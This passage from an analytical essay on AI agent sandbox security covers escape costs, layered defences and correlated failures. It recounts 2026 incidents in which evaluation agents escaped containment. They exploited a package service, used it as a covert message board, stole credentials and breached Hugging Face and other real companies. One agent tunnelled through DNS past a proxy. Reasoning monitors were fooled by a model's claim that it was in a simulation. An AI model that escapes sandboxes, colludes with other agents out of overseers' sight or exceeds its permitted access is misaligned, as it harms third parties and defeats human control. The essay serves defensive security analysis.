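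Mythos Preview, with its larger budget, later escaped at least once from each of the four containers, so those zeros did not mean that the containers were secure. Five failures are also weak evidence of security, since by the paper's calculation they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

Anthropic's prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.7 raise the same problem. At the 0.1% success rate for single attempts, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed with probability

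1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

But Anthropic reports a rate of only 5% to 6%, even though the attackers could adapt their attempts, which should have raised the rate above 9.5%.

One likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others, so the attempts are not independent. Suppose that each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success in one situation out of 15, and that attempts in the other 14 always fail, however many are made. A single attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time on average, but 100 attempts produce a success in only about 5.2% of situations. Rounding might also account for the gap. If the true rate for single attempts were 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 5.8% of the time. The two tests may also have counted attempts differently.

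The explanation matters to an operator because fixing a few situations would remove most of the risk if it is concentrated in them. If every situation carries the same small risk, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

An attacker must also choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, short runs would take 40 million tokens per success and long runs 167 million. But short runs are useless against a flaw that takes a long search to find. About 8% of AISI's test tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Marchand and colleagues likewise found that repeated short attempts worked better on some containers and a single long attempt on others.

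### Deterrence and exhaustion

The money, time and tokens needed for an escape can protect a sandbox by deterrence or exhaustion. Deterrence works if the attacker weighs them against the gain and decides not to try. Exhaustion works if the attacker tries but runs out of any of them before getting out.

Cost deters an attacker only if it affects the attacker's decisions, and it may not affect those of an agent that breaks out to finish a task. The agent spends its operator's money, and its training may have rewarded it for persisting. In the first SandboxEscapeBench tests, Opus 4.5 used its whole budget whenever it failed, whereas GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failures. This difference probably came from how the companies trained the models, since a higher price per token gives neither model a reason to stop. GPT-5.2 often stopped to ask for authorisation, and it escaped about half as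 often as GPT-5.

Exhausting the attacker's resources is more promising against such an agent, because its operator controls its computing time. The operator can stop each run after a fixed number of tokens or hours and enforce that limit from outside the sandbox, so the limit holds even if the effort of escaping doesn't deter the agent.

The limit has to cover all runs together. A company that starts 1,000 agents a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of escaping, has a 63% chance of at least one escape that day, even if each run is short. Limits also interfere with useful work, because a long programming task may need as many tokens as a long search for a flaw.

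An outside attacker sets his own budget, so the operator's limit may hardly affect him. He can install a copy of the same sandbox on his own computers, have a model search it for a flaw, and test the exploit there, where nobody is monitoring. He can then deliver the finished exploit by prompt injection, so the victim's agent has to run only a few commands. Marchand and colleagues found that some models did much better when told which weakness to look for. Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks. A finished exploit would save the agent far more work than that kind of hint.

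An attacker can reuse an exploit against every company with the same sandbox, so operators have to leave little worth stealing or update the software before the attacker uses the exploit on them.

### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier tools for finding bugs did, but they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". The economics partly support this expectation, because a project that spends $20,000 on a search and fixes what it finds protects everyone who installs the update, while later attackers have to search for the flaws that remain. If the project removed 90% of the flaws and the rest were no harder to find, an attacker would need about ten times as many runs to find one.

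Automated searches were already finding software flaws before Mythos Preview. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that the finalists in a 2025 competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in open-source software already in use. The paper also finds that agents work best in a structured process that tests each suspected flaw, which greatly reduces false alarms.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By April 2026, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic was having people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. Models can propose fixes too, but someone still has to check that each fix doesn't break the software, and every operator then has to install it. The first two escapes in the Trail of Bits test depended on this delay.

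Until maintainers can fix flaws as fast as they are found, cheap searches probably help attackers more than defenders, since an attacker needs only one route out of a sandbox that maintainers haven't closed. This favours sandboxes with little code to search. A team can examine Firecracker more thoroughly than the larger QEMU, although the host's kernel is a large target with either.

Carlini and colleagues also distinguish protections that set a hard barrier from those that mainly make an attack tedious. Tedium used to add to the work factor because human attackers get tired and charge by the hour. A model can repeat dull steps thousands of times, so these protections may lose much of their value. Engineers applying the cost standard therefore need to re-estimate the strength of protections they had judged by human effort.

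Measuring the cost of the next escape after each round of repairs would settle whether the standard still works. Testers would take a fully updated, carefully configured sandbox with no planted weaknesses and have the strongest available agents attack it with steadily larger budgets. They would count the cost of every failed run and record whether monitoring detected the attempts. Maintainers would then fix whatever the agents had used, and the testers would start again.

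About 3,000 independent runs without an escape would show with 95% confidence that the chance of escape per run was below 0.1%, for that model and budget. At $80 each, those runs would cost about $240,000. If the agents did escape, the trend in the price of an escape would matter more than any single figure. If the price rose several-fold with each round of repairs, defenders would be leaving fewer flaws to find and could eventually make an escape too expensive for most attackers. If it stayed at a few thousand dollars, repairs alone would not make the sandbox strong enough to protect anything valuable.

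## Whether several layers of defence hold better than one

If a sandbox costs only a few thousand dollars to break, its operator can add more protections behind it, so that when one fails the others may still stop an attack. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It works well when an attacker has to defeat each protection separately, but badly when a single flaw defeats them all.

### Eight layers, from the model outwards

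Suppose that a coding assistant opens a project whose documentation contains hidden instructions. They tell the agent to find the developer's cloud credentials, send them to a stranger and delete the project. A fully layered design gives the operator eight chances to prevent or limit the harm:

1. **Model training and classifiers.** The model may ignore the instructions because of its training. If it obeys them, a classifier, a second model that reviews each action, may block the command. According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" catches about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.
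2. **Process sandbox.** If the command runs, the kernel refuses to open the files and network connections that the sandbox's rules forbid.
3. **Separate kernel.** The agent may exploit a kernel flaw to remove those rules. Inside a virtual machine, this gives it control of the guest's kernel but not of the developer's computer.
4. **File limits.** An agent that controls the guest can still reach only the folders that the host shares with it. Cowork can share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. That would keep the agent from deleting the project, though it might still overwrite the files.
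5. **Egress control.** If a shared folder contains the credentials after all, network rules enforced outside the guest can block the connection to the stranger's address.
6. **Absent credentials.** The stranger may be able to receive files through an address on the allowlist. If the operator has kept the real keys out of the sandbox, the agent can send only placeholders.
7. **Monitoring.** If the agent sends something valuable anyway, people or programs outside the sandbox may notice and stop it before it takes more.
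8. **Limits on damage.** The operator can restore deleted or altered files from a saved copy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's state in under ten milliseconds by recording only what has changed. Another design groups an agent's actions into units that the operator can undo, and it undid all of them in its developers' own tests. Neither can bring back a stolen file.

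The first layer is a probabilistic defence, while layers 2 to 6 are deterministic controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends setting separate limits on files, network access and credentials for each tool, so that a faulty tool exposes only what it needed for its job.

### Anthropic's three combinations

Few products use all eight layers. Anthropic has built three combinations, and the choice between them depends largely on how well the user can judge what the agent is doing.

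The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and starts each session with fresh files. The agent cannot reach the user's computer, so the user has nothing to approve. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's own files.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. At first, the developer had to approve every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, which cut requests by 84%. But a privileged program outside the sandbox still controls whether the sandbox's limits apply to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead that program to run a command without them.

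Many Cowork users can't read shell commands, so asking for their approval would do little to protect them. Anthropic instead used a full virtual machine with six isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still hold if the agent gained root inside it. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic deliberately kept them simple because the outer two provide most of the protection.

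### Seven layers and a score for each

Whiteley recommended the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy to buyers. Its developer's introduction, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, lists seven layers of defence, divided by function: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It leaves out the model's training, which affects what an agent chooses to do, because a sandbox only limits what the agent can do.

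The full scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the strength scale as follows:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The code inside can ignore or undo the limit | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, but the operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic has to pass |
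| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

No product covers all seven layers well, so the taxonomy's advice is to combine products and take the higher score at each layer. The next table combines E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker, with Warden, a tool that enforces policies on agents. A dash means the product does not deal with that layer.

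| Layer | Claude Code | E2B | Warden | E2B with Warden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource limits | – | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of actions | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Logging | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

E2B alone fails the taxonomy's test for data theft because code in the sandbox can read any secrets the operator supplies, but E2B combined with Warden passes.

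The scores help a buyer find a missing layer, but they are little help in judging whether the layers would fail together. Warden supplies all three improvements in the last column, so one flaw in Warden might undo all three. The guide does account for one such dependence by rating any layer that relies on the sandbox's boundary no higher than the boundary itself, since an agent that escapes the sandbox bypasses both.

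Products with the same score can also differ in quality. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products in their default configurations. Firecracker, as E2B sets it up, could make only 55 different system calls to the host. The monitor in microsandbox, another microVM product, had no system-call filter, so an attacker who took it over would face one barrier fewer. Under the taxonomy's rules, both designs would earn a 4 for isolation. E2B's default for self-hosting operators had also kept the same Firecracker version for 399 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their six measurements into one score, because operators facing different threats need to weigh them differently.

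### What four layers are worth

The usual case for layers rests on multiplication. If each of four layers fails to stop one attack in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now add an event that occurs in one attack out of 50 and defeats all four layers together, such as an exploit for a kernel that they share. The chance of a breach becomes

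0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0201, or about 1 in 50

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Once one is possible, a further layer helps only if the same event doesn't defeat it too:

| Design | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four layers and a 1-in-50 event that defeats them all | About 1 in 50 |
| A fifth layer that the event also defeats | About 1 in 50 |
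| A fifth layer that the event does not affect | About 1 in 500 |

In the third row, adding the fifth layer reduces the risk by less than 0.5 per cent, while halving the probability of the common event would halve it.

Many kinds of failure could defeat several layers of a sandbox at once. Anthropic suggests that developers combine container isolation, network restrictions, file controls and a proxy that checks requests. On an ordinary Linux machine, the first three may all depend on the same kernel. In Cowork, an agent with root inside the guest could defeat four of the six mechanisms at once. If a single proxy filters traffic, inserts credentials and keeps the log, all three layers fail when someone takes it over. A stolen administrator password could be worse still, because it may let the thief change every layer that scores 2 or less.

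### The weakest route

Multiplying the failure rates is also valid only if the attacker has to pass every layer. Suppose stolen files can leave either through the virtual machine's boundary, which has the four independent layers, or through an approved upload service, where a single check fails one time in ten. The attacker will use the upload service and succeed one time in ten, even though the four layers together fail only one time in 10,000.

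The same holds for cost. If an attacker has to pay to defeat each layer on a route, the price of a breach is

*C* = the lowest total among all the routes

Suppose an attacker can breach a sandbox either by defeating the virtual machine for $5,000 and then the network filter behind it for $3,000, or by getting past the upload check for $200. Doubling the cost of defeating the virtual machine raises the price of the first route from $8,000 to $13,000, but the attacker can still get through the upload check for $200.

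The taxonomy's developer says the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and real credentials inside, and calls it "a false sense of security". Agent software can leave similar gaps between tools. IronClaw, one of the systems that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examines, restricts a tool's file access when the agent calls the tool directly, but not when the call goes through an MCP server. NemoClaw avoids most of this problem by running the whole agent in a sandbox.

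It is often better to check an agent's actions at one point that every route has to cross. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, checks the requests the browser sends rather than clicks and keystrokes. Any change the agent makes to a website must eventually reach the site as a request, so the sandbox doesn't have to anticipate every way of clicking. However, a flaw in the checking program could leave every route unprotected, which is a good reason to keep the program small and test it thoroughly.

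### Why different designs fail together

Engineers have long made protections differ from one another so that they are less likely to share the same failures. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who considered in the early nineteenth century how different calculations could reveal errors in Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed several versions of the same program, hoping they would not contain the same mistakes.

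Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied research on software diversity to computer attacks. They say that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, different versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. The combined systems were still much more reliable, on average, than any single version, though less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

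Their formula for two layers, *A* and *B*, is

P(both fail) = *Q*<sub>A</sub> × *Q*<sub>B</sub> + covariance

*Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the average chances that layers A and B miss an attack. The covariance measures how much the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if their weaknesses are unrelated, positive if they overlap, and negative if each layer is strong where the other is weak.

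The following invented figures show how much it matters. A tenth of the attacks are disguised as routine work, and the operator already has layer A and must choose a second:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | C misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Disguised | 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 10% |

A and C together miss only 1% of attacks, while A and B together miss 6.4%, even though B is slightly better than C on average. These figures assume that the layers fail independently within each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn against just buying the two products with the best averages. They also want testers to publish results for each kind of attack, because buyers can't tell from an average which products work well together.

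They distinguish three ways of making layers differ, each of which has an equivalent in a sandbox:

- **Separation** keeps common influences away from the layers. For example, an operator can keep the logs on a different machine, under a different administrator's account.
- **Forced diversity** means building the layers in different ways, as with gVisor's separately written kernel.
- **Tailored diversity** means choosing each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Claude's training was nearly useless in Anthropic's phishing exercise because the malicious request came from the legitimate user. A rule that blocks outgoing connections does not depend on who made the request, so it suits this weakness well.

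*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), an early paper on containing AI, grouped sandboxing methods into categories, such as physical isolation and restrictions built into a programming language. Methods in the same category tend to have the same limits, so the paper also recommended combining as many categories as practical.

### Attackers who choose and remember

The practice of assigning probabilities to failures comes from fields where faults have natural causes. Littlewood and Strigini defend its use in security because a defender cannot know when the next attack will come or what form it will take. But they acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks and may exploit a hole intensively once they find it.

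A calculation based on averages can badly understate the risk. An attacker who learns that layers A and B are both weak against disguised attacks will send only those, raising the chance of getting past both from 6.4% to 64%. With A and C, the chance rises from 1% to 8%, which is still a serious increase but leaves the operator far better off than with A and B.

An adaptive attacker can also keep its progress. Suppose each of four layers stops nine attempts in ten. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, a breach takes 10,000 runs on average. If the attacker can keep its place after defeating each layer, a breach takes about 40 attempts, because the 10 attempts needed per layer add up instead of multiplying.

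OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July incident that independent controls force a group of agents to get round all of them "simultaneously". But the incident it describes was easier, because an agent got past the controls one at a time. The agent gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox, and the outbound network controls still blocked it until it bypassed them through the shared package service. The second layer stopped the agent for a while, but nothing took away the root access it had already gained.

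An operator can end the session and rebuild the sandbox after a suspicious failure, so that the attacker has to start again from the first layer. The chance of escape is then again the product of the chances of breaching each layer. This works only if the attacker can't store notes or tools somewhere that survives the rebuild, and it doesn't help against an outsider who rehearses each step on a private copy of the sandbox.

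### Standard parts and home-made ones

Anthropic's standard isolation tools held while its own proxy failed, so an operator should probably choose an established hypervisor over building its own. But an attacker who can upload files through an approved service doesn't need to attack the hypervisor, so a hypervisor's clean record in such incidents is weak evidence of its strength. When the Trail of Bits engineer gave a model no easier way out, it escaped from QEMU, a standard virtual machine monitor, three times. The package service at OpenAI was also another company's product, though its main purpose was to distribute software, not to contain an attacker.

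OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. It now requires untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of computers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing services that the code could use to get around both layers. These measures are sensible, but the two layers will be independent only if no single account, configuration error or software flaw can open both.

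### When a stronger wall hides the agent

A new layer can also weaken an old one. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not monitor what happened inside it. The virtual machine that confined the agent also hid the agent's activity from the detection software, which could detect only a single process.

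Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. And if a poisoned document leads an agent to misuse its permitted access by sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this causes some delay and misses some attacks.

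Virtual-machine introspection, which *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes as observing a guest from a privileged monitor outside it, could restore some of the monitoring lost when an agent moves from a process sandbox into a virtual machine. An agent with root inside the guest could not simply switch off such a monitor. But the monitor would have to interpret memory that the agent controls, and a flaw in the monitor could give the agent a new way out. An operator planning such a move should therefore count the lost monitoring as a drawback and arrange a replacement.

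### Complexity and false confidence

Critics of defence in depth say that each layer adds code, settings and exceptions, and that operators then trust the whole more than they should. Several of the cases above support them. Claude Code's approval requests were meant to add oversight, but Anthropic admits they may have led some users to stop paying attention. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to one layered configuration, explains its design at length partly so that people can allow another address or add a check without breaking what the existing layers enforce. OpenAI says that gaps often arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks.

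Layers also cause practical problems, and operators may weaken them in response. Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent loop outside, and argues that this made little difference to security because the agent's code still runs inside. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because they were hard to inspect in the virtual machine. Both changes had good practical reasons, but they left more software running outside the boundary.

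Some layers make a system simpler, which is the best reply to the objection that layers add complexity. Removing a credential from the sandbox, disconnecting an unused network device or making a folder read-only leaves the operator with less to guard and adds little or no code for an attacker to exploit. Such measures deserve priority over another proxy or reviewing model. The objection doesn't justify relying on a single boundary, because Trail of Bits showed what can happen when an agent has only one to break. But it is a good reason to ask which attack each new layer would stop that the existing ones would miss.

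In his TechRadar article, Whiteley identifies a different source of false confidence. The taxonomy has no layer for responding after containment fails, such as a shutdown switch or the automatic replacement of stolen credentials, and its logging score does not measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. A stack of products could therefore score well on all seven layers and still leave the operator unable to respond.

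### Tests for shared failures

Checking each layer separately won't reveal a common cause of failure. Attacking the complete system a few hundred times won't either, since testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a breach to show with 95% confidence that the risk per attempt was below 1 in 10,000. Starting the test behind a layer that has already failed takes much less effort. For example, testers can give an agent root access in the guest and see whether it can still read other files, reach a forbidden address or stop the logs.

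They can do the same for each shared component:

- If the testers take over the proxy, do the network rules, the protection of credentials and the log all fail?
- If they use one administrator's account, how many layers can they switch off?
- If a flaw in the host's kernel gives them control, does any limit outside that machine still apply?
- If the monitoring service stops, do agents keep running unobserved?

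Testers should send the same attacks to each layer that judges or filters actions and compare which ones get through. Suppose each of two layers misses 10 attacks out of 100. If their failures were independent, about one attack would get past both. If eight do, the layers share a weakness, and the operator should replace one with something different instead of adding a third of the same kind. Testers also need to record the kind of attack and let a capable agent adapt its methods, keep its footholds and share what it learns.

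An operator can run the taxonomy's own test program inside a combination of products after every change to catch a layer that someone has switched off by accident. The program does not attempt an escape, and it cannot detect monitoring outside the sandbox.

OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test its research systems. These tests should find gaps faster than an annual review by people. But if models from the same family act as the agent, the reviewer and the tester, all three may overlook the same things. Using outside testers, or a model from another developer, would make that less likely.

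## Whether a breach is noticed in time: the incidents of 2026

By Schwartau's formula, a sandbox has to hold for longer than its operator takes to detect and stop an attack. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of agents that reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed. OpenAI's account gives the time of many events to the minute, so the formula can now be applied with real numbers instead of invented ones.

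### One package service with three roles

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software before it decides what safeguards they need. The July incident arose from one such test, ExploitGym, in which an agent tries to exploit flaws in software. The testers wanted to measure the models' full ability, so they left out the protections in OpenAI's public products.

The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service, inside its research network. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. It ended up with three roles, only one of which OpenAI had intended:

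- **Route out.** By exploiting flaws in Artifactory, agents made it send requests to the internet for them.
- **Store of credentials.** Many workloads used the same login to the service. Agents turned that login into administrator rights and later used the service to share keys they had found elsewhere.
- **Message board.** Agents that were meant to work alone left files for one another. They needed no flaw for this, because the shared login let them write to the service.

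In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a file missing from its task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated the later traffic with Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents on the board were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Many already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking because they believed the grading program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores, and an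 operator could not have counted on the agents to stop once an attack no longer helped them.

### From the first breach to the shutdown

The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and going online without permission | 54 days |
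| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to the evaluation and let the run continue | 22 days |
| 4–6 July | The package service fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover that agents have taken it over, and rebuild it | 14 days from the discovery |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet through a different flaw | Nearly 12 days |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | More than 8 days from the first theft |
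| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | 3 days |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reports unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs of the evaluation and connects its agents with the attack | – |

The agents began with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left on the public internet. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

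Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files that its own agents had stored.

The timestamps supply all three terms of the formula. Agents went back online at 00:06 on 8 July and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so *P*, the time available to stop them, was 76.5 hours. *D*, the time until the alert on 19 July, was 276 hours, and *R*, the time from the alert to the first stopped runs, was 5.6 hours:

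76.5 < 276 + 5.6

OpenAI took nearly four times as long to act as the time it had available. Even an instant response to the alert would have been too late to make a difference to Hugging Face. With the same response time, OpenAI would have needed the alert within 71 hours of the agents' return to the internet to act in time.

The response was also too slow to protect OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 on 19 July, while staff were investigating the alert, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage. These included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, which an intruder might have used to interfere with the monitoring. By 15:59, agents had broken out of a container and controlled the machine it ran on.

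### Prevention, recognition and the decision to stop

This calculation treats the alert of 19 July as the moment of detection, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The total delay from 26 May is 54 days whichever sign counts as detection. If the alert of 27 June counts, detection took 32 days and response took 22. If the observation in late May counts, detection took almost no time and response took nearly all of the 54 days. More sensors would shorten the time to detection, but they would not help a company that already has the information and does not act on it.

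Prevention failed first: OpenAI's block on direct connections held, but the agents could reach a service that was itself online. The repair of 5–6 July removed the shared login from new workloads and closed the known route to administrator rights, but it left the service in place. Agents found another flaw in it within about a day of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI had also trained the model behind those agents while the message board and the internet route were open, so any habits the model had picked up would have remained after the service was rebuilt and the messages erased.

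On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator rights without needing a new flaw.

The breach was not recognized in time because information did not reach the people who needed it. The staff who investigated the alert in June knew that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. When the service failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. The observation from late May had not reached them either.

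There were also signs outside the company. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes other OpenAI agents that had been leaving messages on a small German programming wiki since May, although their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The wiki's administrator noticed and began deleting the pages, but the agents kept posting.

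The decision on 27 June is the hardest failure to excuse, because the on-call staff had traced the activity to its source and still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI's account suggests a misjudgement more than a lack of authority, though the company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Stopping the run then, two weeks before the first theft from Hugging Face, might not have prevented the theft, since other evaluations used the same service.

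OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it did not apply to these evaluations. The system uses AI models to read an agent's written reasoning and flag suspicious plans. According to OpenAI, the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. The alert also might not have been enough, since an alert in June had not been.

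### OpenAI's repairs and the September incident

On 20 July, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in microVMs, initially denied them all outbound network access, and then removed the package service from that environment. The last two changes closed the route the agents had used. A microVM alone would not have closed it, because the agents could have reached the package service from inside one as they had from a container.

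The company's monitors also now send the most severe alerts to staff at any hour, and the company aims to notify them within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Had this rule been in place, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July should have led to a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

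An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report on it. An agent in training had a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a proxy blocked the request. The agent then found that DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, could still reach the internet, and used it to get a test question to the chatbot. It sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for further ways to reach the web.

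Detection was far better than in July. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the run should have shut down automatically and did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allows for a decision.

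Little was lost, because the agent's questions contained clues from a public blog post. But a password would have fit in a single question, and even a 15-minute delay would have been too long to protect it.

In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, while the second largely held. The training had correctly penalised this kind of behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI abandoned that model's training run and paused the training of its other most capable models.

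Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since it announced its new security measures on 18 August, and concludes that those measures were insufficient. That is fair for prevention and the shutdown, but he doesn't account for the improvement in detection. Kahn also mentions a claim by the research firm Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to the claim when he wrote.

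### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. The review found three incidents, spread over six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
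- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

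None of these agents had to get past a barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic believed the models had no internet access and had told them so. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to find and exploit previously unknown flaws before they could get out.

If isolation is missing, *P* is zero, and engineers can't learn from the incident how long a working barrier would have lasted. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is how often a model that might have had a connection used it to break into somebody's systems, not the chance of escaping from a sandbox. Missing isolation is also simpler to fix, because testers can check from inside the environment whether a connection works before they start. A barrier that was later defeated would have passed such a check, and OpenAI says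 it had "tested and validated" its sandbox before July.

A lack of isolation still harms people, and Anthropic was slow to discover the three incidents. The earliest happened in April, but the company did not find them until 23 and 24 July, when it read old transcripts. The two victims it had contacted by the time of the announcement had not noticed anything.

The first search was also incomplete. It missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August and reported in a later assessment. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Each of the seven runs involved lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so live monitoring would have had time to interrupt some of them.

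Anthropic has also changed its mind about why the agents acted as they did after getting out through the open connection. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

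A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that review transcripts after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests. A simple alarm for any outside connection from a supposedly offline machine would not have depended on interpreting the model's reasoning.

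Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one other case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by AISI. A strong sandbox would have made no difference, because AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

### A badly built sandbox, or the limits of ordinary engineering

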